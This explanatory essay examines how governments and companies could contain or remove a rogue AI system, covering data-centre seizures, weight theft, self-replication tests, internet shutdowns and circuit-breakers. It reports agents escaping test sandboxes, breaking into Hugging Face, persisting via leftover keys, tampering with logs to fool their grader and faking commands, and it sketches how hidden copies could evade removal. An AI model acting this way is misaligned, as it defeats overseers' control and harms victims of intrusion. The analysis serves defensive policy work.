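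Training a model of this size on the same server would be impractical. DeepSeek-R1, which has fewer weights, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, according to a comparison by Scher and colleagues. If each of the eight chips performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the server would need almost 32 years to do this, while a cluster of 4,000 such chips would need about 23 days. Newer chips are faster, but even at four times the speed the single server would take eight years.

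Controlling the large data centres therefore matters much more for training a model than for running it. What a raid can still achieve depends on how widely the weights have spread.

### One site

Seizure works best while the model is still in training and everything is in one place. The police can stop the training run and take the saved versions, and nobody can start again without finding thousands of other chips.

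Once a model has been trained, investigators also have to establish that nobody has copied it. The site's network records are the best evidence, since a terabyte transfer should stand out if someone logs outgoing traffic. But those records would not show an employee carrying out a copy on a portable drive. The developer's staff probably know where the backups are, so the police need their cooperation. The police may get more of it with a court order than with a surprise raid.

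### One developer with many sites

A company that sells a model usually runs copies in several data centres, often in several countries and on other companies' machines. Seizing one building would take away some chips and slow the service. To remove the model, the government needs someone who can order all the sites to delete it, and that means pressuring the company's directors. A raid may show them that the government is serious, and officials may learn from the seized records where the other copies are.

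Training used to be much harder to spread across distant sites. The chips in a training run normally combine their results after every step, and a step may take only seconds, so a slow connection between sites would leave the chips idle most of the time. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind reduced this communication by having each group of chips train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before combining results with the other groups. In their experiments on small language models, eight groups matched the performance of ordinary training while exchanging 500 times less data.

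An example with invented timings shows how much this helps. Two sites train the trillion-weight model, each step takes 30 seconds, and combining results means sending about a terabyte over the 10-gigabit line, which takes 14 minutes. If the sites did this after every step, they would wait 14 minutes for every 30 seconds of training. Doing it every 500 steps lets them train for a little over four hours between waits.

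In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a method of this kind to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 112 H100 chips across three continents. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per weight for each token of training text), this took about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a sixtieth of what DeepSeek-R1 took. The gap may have narrowed since then. Large companies have also trained models across their own sites, linked by fast private lines. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra in several data centres.

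Twenty medium-sized data centres look like ordinary cloud business, so inspectors would have to notice that they were working together. INTELLECT-1, for example, was trained on chips in groups of eight. Each group would have been below the 16-chip limit that Scher and colleagues propose for unmonitored sites, even though the whole run was large enough to need approval under their agreement.

Closing one site does less to stop a training run when the work is spread across many. If each of twenty sites does 5% of the work and the police close three, the run continues at 85% of its former speed. With DiLoCo's method, every site also holds a complete copy of the weights, so training at more sites creates more copies.

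However, spreading chips across several sites hardly changes the total number needed. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each still need 100,000 chips, which somebody has to buy, ship and power. Sales records are therefore likely to remain useful for longer than satellite pictures, unless the chips were smuggled.

### Stolen weights

If someone steals the weights, seizing the original developer's building does not affect the thief's copy. The seizure could still stop the developer from training a better model for the thief to take next, and investigators might learn from the records what was taken and when.

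The police's options depend on who has the stolen copy. A foreign intelligence service can run it in a guarded government building, out of the courts' reach. A criminal gang has to rent or buy a suitable server, so the police may trace the payment and seize the machine, but the gang could already have sent the file to someone else. The thief can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, which takes far less compute than the original training.

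Preventing theft of a model's weights is more promising than recapturing copies, because the file is so large. If a developer limited the data leaving the machines that hold the weights to 10 megabits a second, a thief would need almost ten days to send what would otherwise take 14 minutes, which would give staff much longer to notice. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in 2025. They do not help against an employee with a portable drive, and they cannot be set to zero because the model's answers still have to reach customers.

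### Published weights

Closing down a developer that has published its model's weights would prevent its next model but, like legal withdrawal, would not remove the copies people already have. Police could still seize the hardware of an individual misusing the model.

The investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face shows how ordinary it is to run a copy like this. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), commercial AI services refused to analyse the attacker's commands because their safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, on its own servers. It examined more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and none of the stolen credentials had to leave its systems. Zhipu could not have switched this copy off, which helped Hugging Face but would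 equally help an attacker running the model.

When Hugging Face published this account, it did not know what had attacked it and thought the attacker might be using an open-weight model. The attacker turned out to be OpenAI's agents, so a company could stop them. Next time there may be no company that can, since OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon have comparable abilities.

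### Whether an AI system can copy itself

In all four situations so far, people decide where the copies go. An AI system that copied itself would have to obtain its own weights, get access to suitable chips, install itself on them and keep running while people tried to remove it. If it rented the chips, it would also need money.

METR (2024) described how "autonomous replication and adaptation", a term it had introduced the year before, might become dangerous. Rogue agents might earn money, for example through email fraud, and spend it on chips to run more copies. METR thought the authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden clusters of such agents. Even so, it gave low priority to a separate test for this danger and concentrated on agents' general ability to act alone and adapt. The analysis is now two years old and concerns future systems, so it is weak evidence of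 what today's agents can do.

The best source of measurements is the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In its tests of simplified self-replication, the best models' success rate rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025.

These were controlled tests in which testers told the models to copy themselves, and AISI considered models unlikely to replicate themselves under real conditions. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that AISI found no evidence of harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

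In RepliBench, an earlier set of AISI tests, models in 2025 could rent cloud computers and copy weights out of weakly protected systems, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running. AISI ran the tests in a sealed environment and simulated outside services such as payment processors and cloud providers where it could.

According to AISI, a model that fails some of the necessary tasks probably can't replicate, which is useful evidence of safety. But passing them all doesn't show that a model can do them in sequence, on real systems whose owners are trying to stop it.

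Suppose replication takes four stages and a model has an independent 60% chance of succeeding at each. It would complete all four only 13% of the time, but ten separate attempts would give it a 75% chance of succeeding at least once, unless a failed attempt alerted someone. As success rates rise, safety therefore depends more on whether people notice the failures.

### How two companies stopped the July attack

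The July attack is a real case of agents getting onto machines nobody had given them. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and agents that were supposed to be isolated from the internet reached it on 8 July through a service that supplied them with software packages. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents probing the research network. According to OpenAI, its responders linked this to the hacking tests, but on-call staff advised that the tests did not have to stop.

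On 5 July, after the agents had crashed the package service, responders found that the agents had also gained administrator control over it. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day, the agents got back on the internet by a different route. The responders had not understood the significance of the messages between agents, so they had repaired the software and left the model running.

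Hugging Face noticed the break-in because it used an AI system to sort its security alerts. Its staff closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI acknowledged that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the activity on its own systems by the time the two companies made contact. A victim can therefore end an attack on its own machines without capturing the system behind it, but it can't prevent that system from attacking someone else.

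The agents turned back to OpenAI's own network. An alarm sounded at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 stored credentials and other secrets and took control of a machine outside their assigned environment. On 20 July, OpenAI connected this activity with the Hugging Face break-in, partly because credentials found among the agents' files matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced.

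OpenAI took longer to shut everything down than to find the cause. On 20 July it removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had made and blocked the test from running. By 23 July the company believed it had shut down everything using that family of models, and had locked away the weights. Six days later it found and shut down another version that was still in light use. It also moved the saved versions into restricted storage and removed the copies researchers had kept elsewhere. A government arriving with a warrant should expect to need longer than the ten days OpenAI took to find every running version on its own machines.

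The agents also left behind keys and code that remained after they lost access. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found these in a readable store and used them to regain administrator control. Deleting the first model would not have removed the keys or code.

It matters a lot whether the agents ever left systems that OpenAI could switch off. They ran code outside those systems, on 41 Hugging Face servers, where a small program checked a public page every five seconds for new instructions. They also controlled an application that another company's customer was running on the cloud service Modal. But as far as OpenAI's account shows, the model that decided what to do ran on OpenAI's side throughout the attack. OpenAI's chronology mentions no copying of the weights to outside machines, though it does not expressly rule this out.

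Stopping the tests in OpenAI's own data centres therefore stopped the source of the attack, and the programs left at Hugging Face would have received no further instructions. The largest file that OpenAI describes the agents taking was 731 megabytes. The weights of the trillion-weight model would be more than 1,400 times as large, so moving them by the same roundabout routes would have been slower and easier to notice.

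### Emotet's removal and return

Police forces have some experience removing unwanted software from many machines. Emotet began in 2014 as a program that gave criminals access to people's computers, and grew into a botnet, a network of infected machines controlled by a common operator. The gang behind it let other criminals install their own software, including ransomware, on the infected computers.

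In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took over the Emotet network (Eurojust, *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action*, 2021). DW's *Investigators shut down 'world's most dangerous' malware* (2021) reports that the operation followed a two-year investigation. OCCRP's *Europol* (2021) reports that Emotet used several hundred servers and that Ukrainian police had identified two Ukrainians who took part in the scheme.

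The police worked remotely. They took over the servers that controlled the infected computers and redirected the computers to police servers, according to The Record's *Global operation takes down part of Emotet, world’s most dangerous malware*. They then sent the computers a file that cut them off from the gang and, that April, removed Emotet. The file left any other malicious software in place, according to the US Justice Department in ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET*. A researcher who took part said that the investigators had also found and taken the gang's backups, and that recovery would be very hard.

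Emotet returned in November 2021, ten months after the takeover, when computers infected with another malicious program, TrickBot, began to download a new version of Emotet. TrickBot had survived an attempt by Microsoft and the American military to disable it in 2020. The police had captured nearly everything, but people who knew how to run Emotet were still free, and their partners had a large supply of infected machines.

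The method would suit an attack like the one in July, where programs on many machines receive commands from a model running in a few places. Taking over the model's servers, or the channel that carries the commands, disables the programs on the other machines. The method would work less well if each machine held a full copy of the model and could operate without outside commands, because there would be no central servers to capture.

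In that case, the authorities would have to find nearly every copy. Suppose there are 200, and a coordinated operation has a 95% chance of finding each one. It would probably miss about ten, and the chance of getting all 200 is less than one in 20,000. If the survivors doubled every month, there would be 200 again in a little over four months. Even with a 99% chance of finding each copy, the chance of getting them all is only about 13%. A partial success could still be valuable, because it would give the authorities more time and show investigators how the copies hide, but the search would have to continue.

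### Few copies, and perhaps weak ones

A large AI model is much harder to hide than Emotet because of the hardware it needs. Emotet ran on ordinary office computers. A copy of the trillion-weight model would need about 66 hacked office computers with 16 gigabytes of memory each, and passing data between them for every word would make it very slow. A useful copy needs an AI server. These servers are expensive and use a lot of electricity, and most belong to companies that bill their customers and keep records.

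Cost also limits the number of copies. At an assumed rent of $4 per chip per hour, one eight-chip server costs about $23,000 a month. About 1,200 agents took part in the unsanctioned messaging behind the July attack. One copy of a model can run many agents at once. If a server could handle 50 of them, 1,200 agents would need 24 servers, costing about $550,000 a month. A rogue system could conceivably steal that much, but it would have to keep paying, and someone might notice any of the payments or new accounts.

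An escaped system might also fall behind, because it could not train a much better successor on 24 servers while developers with tens of thousands of chips kept releasing stronger models. Defenders could use those models against it. If this argument is right, governments should expect a small number of copies that fall further behind each month, running on machines that chip makers' sales records could help them find.

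The argument is good for today's largest models but will probably weaken. Storing each weight in half a byte halves the memory needed, usually with some loss of quality, so the example model would fit on three of the 192-gigabyte chips. Distillation can put some of a large model's abilities into a much smaller one. A small model that could hack as well as the ones in the July attack could hide on many more machines.

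Sales records also identify the owner of a chip, who may not know what is running on it. The agents took over a customer's application on the cloud service Modal without breaking into Modal itself. If a system installed itself that way on a legitimate customer's AI servers, the records would lead investigators to an innocent company. That company might be the first to notice the loss of computing power.

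The best place for such a system to find chips may be the company that built it. Ajeya Cotra was one of the investigators from outside OpenAI who examined the July attack. Her personal forecast, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), is that by about the end of February 2027 frontier agents will be able to keep a hidden, lasting deployment running inside an AI company.

A system hidden in this way would never have to move its weights or pay rent. If its copies had all stayed in the developer's data centres, a government could shut them down by closing those centres. But officials would first have to know the system existed, and they would depend on the developer's own monitoring to find out. Agents in the July attack were already tampering with the records of their actions to mislead the program that scored their tests. In about 7% of the transcripts Cotra's team studied,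 an agent pretended to run one command while running another.

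## Worldwide emergency measures against a rogue AI

Closing a developer's data centres would not stop copies of a rogue AI running elsewhere. If the AI had spread to many countries, a government would need a way to reach every copy, including those nobody had found. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for RAND, examines three possible measures: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions, a shutdown of the global internet, and AI tools that would hunt the rogue system. Vermeer chose these because they might work anywhere and the United States could conceivably use them alone and at short notice. He did not find any of them reliable.

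The paper considers worldwide emergency measures only for the most extreme case, in which a rogue AI has spread worldwide or soon will, and officials have established that it is an imminent and catastrophic threat to human well-being and to the survival of the US government. The AI may also be able to keep itself running without human help. In a less extreme case, the measures would probably do more harm than the AI.

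### Electromagnetic pulses

A nuclear explosion in space produces an electromagnetic pulse that induces high voltages in wires and electronics on the ground. These voltages can destroy equipment or force it to restart. The purpose would be to disable the computers running the rogue AI, or the power grid that supplies them.

One explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area receives a weak pulse. The field exceeds 75% of its maximum strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of South Korea. Vermeer therefore estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land, about 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150.

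The attack would work only if four assumptions held. First, the pulse would have to damage enough of the right equipment, which nobody can confirm without setting one off. Ordinary buildings give a good deal of protection. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside to about a tenth, and large data centres may be especially well shielded. Power lines are more exposed because long wires pick up more energy. The attack might therefore black out cities but leave many of the AI's computers intact.

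The United States would also need enough suitable weapons and the means to deliver them. Vermeer thinks the country could probably cover a limited set of sites, but a worldwide effect would take hundreds of detonations.

The third assumption is that the attack would hurt the AI more than it hurt people. If the AI had backups or shielded robots, it might recover while people lacked the electricity, computers and communications they needed to fight it.

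Finally, other nuclear powers would have to not retaliate. The explosions would wreck their infrastructure and look like the start of a nuclear war, even to America's allies. Warning them first might help, but they would need time to check the warning and might refuse to accept it. The United States would then lose the speed and independence that made the option worth considering.

Vermeer thinks all four assumptions are very unlikely to hold, particularly for a worldwide attack.

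### Shutting down the internet

The aim of an internet shutdown would be to stop the rogue AI from copying itself to new machines and coordinating its existing copies. Vermeer considers three parts of the internet that a government might try to disable.

| Part of the internet | What a shutdown would have to reach | What the AI might use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Routing, which directs data between networks | Nearly all the largest network companies, most of them probably outside the United States | Smaller and private networks |
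| Domain names, which stand for numerical addresses | The 12 organisations that run the central directory servers, nine of them American | The numerical addresses themselves |
| Physical connections | More than 1,500 exchange points and 600 undersea cables | Private links, satellites and connections within countries |

The domain name system is the easiest of the three for the United States to reach, but the AI could probably manage without it, because domain names exist to spare people from remembering long numbers. Many networks also keep local copies of the directory, so most lookups would keep working for about a day.

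The physical connections are the hardest to disable. They include exchange points, where separate networks pass traffic to one another, and undersea cables, which carry more than 99% of the traffic between continents. Some exchange points are far busier than others, so a government could cause severe disruption without closing them all. But a thorough disconnection would need near-unanimous agreement between countries and thousands of people working at hundreds of sites. Vermeer expects that even if they disabled every exchange point, traffic would slow but find other routes.

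Slower traffic would hinder copying a model much more than coordination between its copies. At 10 megabits a second, the trillion-weight model in the earlier example would take almost ten days to send, but a thousand-word message would take a fraction of a second. A partial shutdown could therefore keep a large model from spreading quickly, but existing copies could still exchange plans.

Factories, banks, emergency services, traffic control and armed forces all depend on the internet, so a shutdown would do more harm the longer it lasted. Gruetzemacher points out that governments could disrupt a rogue AI without a complete shutdown, though he expects the AI would probably keep spreading.

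Even a perfect internet shutdown would only contain the system. Each copy would still have a computer and electricity, so it could keep running and controlling any equipment connected to it locally. People would have to find and delete the copies while their own communications were badly impaired. If they reconnected the internet before finishing, the surviving copies could spread again.

### AI tools that hunt the rogue system

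The third option is to release software to fight the rogue AI, and Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would spread across computers and use up their processing power, leaving less for the rogue system. A "hunter/killer AI" would find and remove copies of the system. Either would have to reach the same machines as the rogue AI, so its makers would have to build it to break into computers and stay there.

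Digital vermin would also have to change themselves fast enough to survive the rogue AI's attempts to delete them. Their makers would want an off switch for afterwards, but the rogue AI might find and use it, so Vermeer treats the switch as optional. Without one, people could defeat the rogue AI and still have a self-modifying program on their computers that nobody could remove.

A hunter/killer AI would have to be strong enough to defeat a rogue AI while staying under human control, and Vermeer suspects that it can't do both. If it needed human approval for each step, a rogue system acting without approval would outpace it. If it could act freely, its makers would be releasing a second powerful hacking system and relying on it to have the right goals, which nobody can yet guarantee. The first system could have become dangerous because its makers lacked that same guarantee.

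The hunter might have much more computing power than the rogue AI, which may have to steal it from scattered machines, while a government could give the hunter entire data centres. Vermeer thinks this advantage might make up for the restrictions needed to keep the hunter under control. The advantage would be smaller if the rogue AI had already taken over data centres.

Software that hunts other software has a modest precedent in Welchia, a worm released in August 2003. It deleted another worm, Blaster, and tried to install the update that would keep Blaster out. Welchia searched for new machines so aggressively that the traffic disrupted many networks. Its purpose was simple and apparently helpful, and it could not plan or adapt, but it still did a lot of damage to the people it might have helped.

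Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work and less destructive than the other two options. But they are highly speculative, and a government could hardly test one realistically without releasing it onto other people's computers.

### Combining the measures

Vermeer would treat the three options as parts of a layered strategy. In his example, the government first deploys AI hunter tools, then restricts the internet to limit the rogue system's spread, and uses electromagnetic pulses only if everything else has failed. The order matters because the later measures can undermine the hunter tools. The tools need a network to reach their targets, so an internet shutdown would obstruct them as well as the rogue system. A pulse could destroy the data centres that give the tools their advantage.

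He concludes that existing technical tools may not work against a system that has spread worldwide, even if the threat is clear and officials accept severe harm to bystanders. He also concludes that governments should plan together before a crisis, so that they can respond with many coordinated local and national measures rather than rely on one country to act worldwide. Because there may be no effective remedy, he considers it all the more important to prevent such a crisis.

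These conclusions rest on Vermeer's reasoning about what each option would require, not on tests or simulations. He excluded options that needed long negotiations. He also excluded air strikes and microwave weapons, which he thought would be hard to use worldwide. The paper therefore gives good reason to doubt that the United States could stop such a system alone and at short notice, but it shows much less about what many countries could do with preparation.

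### Cutting the power to known sites

Vermeer also leaves out local measures, such as isolating part of a network or cutting the power to a data centre. He thinks they would probably be better when officials can identify specific targets, because they would harm fewer people and would not look like a nuclear attack.

Even a local power cut may be hard to arrange. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials could swiftly and lawfully cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its operator. If the company refused to act, the government would realistically have to go through the courts. They think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable hardware.

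Officials might also be unable to find the system, or they might disconnect its building from the grid and find that backup power keeps it running. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres kept running after losing their grid connection. In that case, someone would have to turn off the machines or the generators on site, which is much easier with the operator's help.

They argue that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to do it. Even the legal authority is developing slowly. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that the Senate blocked an attempt in September to fast-track one bill on the subject. These problems weaken Vermeer's second conclusion too, since a coordinated response made up of local shutdowns only works if each country can carry out its own.

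### Severity classes and circuit-breakers

Gruetzemacher, who peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, offers a way to decide how far emergency measures should go. He starts from the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity that an AI system would need to operate worldwide. Containing the system means taking away enough of these that it can no longer act freely. He groups the measures into three classes, each with different measures for hostile systems and for accidents.

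| Class | Against a hostile system | In an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no major restriction of infrastructure, and at most one facility closed | Closer monitoring; isolation of particular machines | Automatic off switches; steps that need human approval |
| 1: major restrictions on infrastructure | Network shutdowns; denial of computing power; help from other countries | Emergency orders from regulators; division of a national network into separate parts |
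| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdown of power and production | Joint shutdowns by several countries; cutting of cross-border links |

He places AI tools like Vermeer's in Class 1, and notes that electromagnetic pulses could bring about the conditions of Class 2.

An accident here means a failure without a hostile system behind it. For example, many AI agents might react to one another faster than people can follow, as trading programs do in a sudden market crash, and use up money or electricity until something breaks. Separating the agents ends the problem, so an automatic circuit-breaker works well. Power grids and nuclear reactors already have similar devices. Gruetzemacher adds that a breaker should fail safe, disconnecting the system if someone interferes with the breaker.

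A hostile system would adapt to whatever people did. It might learn what level triggers a breaker and stay just below it, or wait for the breaker to reset. Gruetzemacher therefore wants officials to escalate deliberately, with each step requiring more senior approval.

OpenAI's new emergency procedure is close to a Class 0 circuit-breaker. According to Axios, an AI monitor alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the agent's activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In the July attack, responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. Somani and colleagues advised developers to prepare rapid containment measures of this kind.

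A breaker works only if the monitor that triggers it detects the problem. Axios also describes a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring system ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The system missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, so real ones may be easier or harder to catch.

False alarms matter more as measures become more drastic. An automatic breaker with a one-in-a-thousand chance of going off by mistake each day would have about a 31% chance of doing so at least once in a year. A company could tolerate that risk for one data centre, but a country could not for its electricity supply. Gruetzemacher therefore thinks automatic breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2, which he would want used only with very strong evidence and the highest political approval. He makes a possible exception for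 a crisis that has left people unable to carry out a shutdown themselves.

He suggests that officials escalate to the next class of measures when the incident has done roughly as much damage as those measures would cause. This rule is sensible when damage grows slowly. If a system is copying itself, officials would have to act on the damage they expect, because the measures might no longer work by the time the actual damage was that large.

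Speed is especially important just after an escape. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which a very capable system already operates independently but still depends on a few identifiable machines. A narrow measure could stop it then. If officials spent that period seeking approval for each step, they might need much broader measures later.

### Containment and removal

Gruetzemacher divides the response into containment and what he calls threat neutralization. Containment limits what the system can do, but copies of it may survive on machines that are switched off or disconnected. Officials therefore have to remove the threat before they restore power and networks, or the surviving copies could start running again.

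After an accident, this might only mean disabling whatever let the agents coordinate. A hostile system may have prepared for a shutdown. Gruetzemacher imagines one that has hidden pieces of its weights on many consumer devices, with a small program that monitors the news. When the program finds reports that governments are lifting restrictions, it puts the system back together. He accepts that a model spread across such devices might run extremely slowly.

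Hiding a model this way would still be much easier than running it. A terabyte model spread over 10,000 devices would take up about 105 megabytes on each. The system might lose everything if too many devices broke or were replaced, unless it had stored spare pieces. But officials could not treat months of inactivity as proof that it was gone.

Ordinary computer intrusions already pose a version of this problem, as Emotet's return and the keys left behind in the July attack showed.

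Gruetzemacher would use Vermeer's hunter/killer AI after containment, because searching for copies takes time, whereas cutting off power or network access limits the system at once. He would also restart computers in a restricted "safe mode" and keep them there until investigators had checked them. The only sure method he identifies is to leave some of the shutdown in place indefinitely or replace the affected equipment, and he doubts governments would do either unless the incident had come close to ending civilisation.

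They would be under great pressure to restart early, because every day without power or networks would do more harm. Good evidence for the decision would also be hard to get, because a dormant system and a deleted one look the same from outside.

### Working out who is responsible

The framework covers how officials should treat a hostile system and an accident, but not how they would detect an incident and establish what kind it is. RAND explored that uncertainty in crisis exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, held over two months beginning in spring 2025. Vermeer was one of the organisers.

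The participants played senior members of the US National Security Council who had to advise the president. In the first part of the two-hour exercise, a huge cyberattack hits self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people die in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks come in from around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The second part is set a week later, after officials have confirmed that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents have spread worldwide and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and their goals are unknown.

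In the first part, the participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed:

- If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to stop China from exploiting the crisis elsewhere, particularly around Taiwan.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China.
- If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks and keep the agents from spreading.

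The United States could not mobilise against China and also ask it for close cooperation. If it mistook a rogue AI's attack for a Chinese one, military action against China would destroy the cooperation needed against the AI. If China were the real attacker, cooperating with it could expose American networks to it.

Waiting for better evidence was risky too. Participants in every run worried about further attacks and said that uncertainty about these attacks would push them towards more aggressive action, even though the lack of information also made it hard to choose a response.

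The July attack suggests this problem is realistic. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face break-in to connect it with its own models, even with the agents' files to help. If someone had been running a downloaded model on rented machines, perhaps no developer would have had that evidence.

No matter who was responsible, the participants would still strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These are mostly the local measures that Vermeer leaves out. But participants doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown, and wanted to know which systems were most at risk and how to disconnect them without turning off everything else.

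Every group wanted to counterattack once it knew it faced a rogue AI, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. That is little evidence of how likely such a situation is, because the organisers had written a scenario in which the agents were already everywhere. Smith and colleagues count only 17 of the 50 participants as current or former government officials, and the rest as analysts. The exercises are more useful for showing which questions officials would need to answer than for predicting what officials would do.

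AI companies now also rehearse such crises, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. This could help with attribution, since a model's developer is most likely to recognise it.

Participants in all four runs also wanted a private channel to China, set up before any crisis, for discussing a rogue AI. The incident hotline that the White House has since arranged could serve that purpose if both governments could still trust their communications. They would also have to trust each other's account of events, because a government that had launched the attack itself would have good reason to blame a rogue AI.

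## Weighing harm to bystanders against the danger

Officials facing a possible rogue AI would have to respond before they knew how dangerous it was, and almost any response would hurt people who had nothing to do with it. One way to decide is to compare the expected loss a measure would prevent with the expected harm it would cause, though this comparison leaves out a lot.

### Comparing a narrow measure with a broad one

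Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe if nobody acts, and *L* the loss it would cause. A measure has a chance *s* of preventing the catastrophe. It does certain harm *C*, and there is a chance *e* that it escalates into a larger conflict, with a loss of *E*. Acting is worthwhile if

*p* × *s* × *L* > *C* + *e* × *E*.

The left side is the loss the measure is expected to prevent, and the right side is the harm it is expected to do.

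All the numbers in this example are invented. Let *L* be 10,000 and *E* be 5,000. A narrow measure has *s* = 0.3, *C* = 1 and *e* = 0.02, so its expected harm is 1 + 100 = 101. It prevents an expected loss of 3,000 × *p*, so it is worthwhile once *p* is above 3.4%. A broad measure has *s* = 0.6, *C* = 500 and *e* = 0.10, so its expected harm is 500 + 500 = 1,000. It prevents an expected loss of 6,000 × *p*, so it is worthwhile once *p* is above 16.7%.

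The broad measure is the better choice only when *p* is above 30%. Below that, the extra harm it does outweighs the extra protection it offers.

| Chance of catastrophe | Net benefit of the narrow measure | Net benefit of the broad measure | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −41 | −880 | Do nothing |
| 10% | 199 | −400 | Narrow |
| 20% | 499 | 200 | Narrow |
| 50% | 1,399 | 2,000 | Broad |

Escalation accounts for 100 of the narrow measure's 101 units of expected harm. If the narrow measure were as likely to escalate as the broad one, its threshold would also rise to 16.7%, leaving almost no reason to prefer it. The case for narrow measures therefore depends heavily on whether the other side retaliates.

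The results are very different if the system has already spread to many places. Suppose *s* falls to 0.02 for the narrow measure and 0.1 for the broad one, while the harms stay the same. The narrow measure is now worthwhile only if *p* is above 50.5%. The broad measure is never worthwhile, because even if catastrophe were certain, it would prevent only as much expected loss as it caused. A government could therefore be right to refuse a shutdown now even if it should have ordered one a month earlier, before the system spread.

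Officials could also try the narrow measure first and use the broad one if it fails. When *p* is 50%, the narrow measure reduces the chance of catastrophe to 35%. Following it with the broad measure adds a net benefit of 1,100, for a total of 2,499, compared with 2,000 for the broad measure alone. But the system may spread while officials wait to see whether the narrow measure has worked, in which case the broad measure would no longer be worth using. With these numbers, starting with the narrow measure is better only if there is at least a 55% chance that the broad measure will still be fully effective later.

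### What the sum leaves out

Nobody knows *p* with any precision. The survey of AI researchers that Scher and colleagues cite asked about AI in general, but an official would need an estimate for a particular project or escaped system.

Suppose one adviser puts *p* at 2%, another puts it at 50%, and a minister trusts them equally. The first adviser would recommend doing nothing, and the second would recommend the broad measure. The minister averages their estimates to get 26%, and at that probability the narrow measure is best, although neither adviser recommended it.

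The size of the loss is just as uncertain. Someone who expects human extinction might make *L* a hundred times larger, which would lower the broad measure's threshold from 16.7% to about 0.17%. A slight suspicion would then justify doing enormous harm. The sum is less trustworthy when *L* is very large, because the decision then depends on small probabilities that people are bad at estimating.

The sum also adds up everyone's losses regardless of who bears them. If a shutdown saves a thousand people but cuts the power to ten patients' ventilators, it counts as a large gain, even though the ten never agreed to it. A government may also care less about harm abroad. If all of the broad measure's certain harm fell on foreigners and the government counted it at a tenth of its real size, *C* would fall from 500 to 50 and the threshold from 16.7% to 9.2%. The government would then act much too readily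 while believing it was being careful.

### The unilateralist's curse

Weighing the harm to bystanders against the danger doesn't settle who may decide to intervene. If several governments could each sabotage a project alone, the first to act would probably be the one with the highest estimate of the danger, and so the one most likely to have overestimated it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, compare this to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overvalued the item.

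In their model, *N* actors each estimate the true value *v* of an action, with an independent random error. Let *F*(*x*) be the chance that an error is below *x*. If the action is harmful (*v* < 0), the chance that a given actor wrongly thinks it worthwhile is 1 − *F*(−*v*), and the chance that at least one actor does is 1 − *F*(−*v*)^*N*.

If the true value of acting is −1 and actors estimate it with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1, a single actor mistakenly acts about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one acts is about 50% with four actors and 82% with ten. This can happen even if none of them is selfish or biased.

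Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse works in reverse when any one actor can block an action. Their examples include the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. If an action has a true value of +1 and the errors are the same as before, there is a 58% chance that at least one of five members will wrongly veto it.

States will therefore tend to use narrow measures too often and broad ones too rarely. A single state can sabotage a data centre, but a worldwide halt needs the agreement of nearly every important government, so the one that most underestimates the danger can prevent it.

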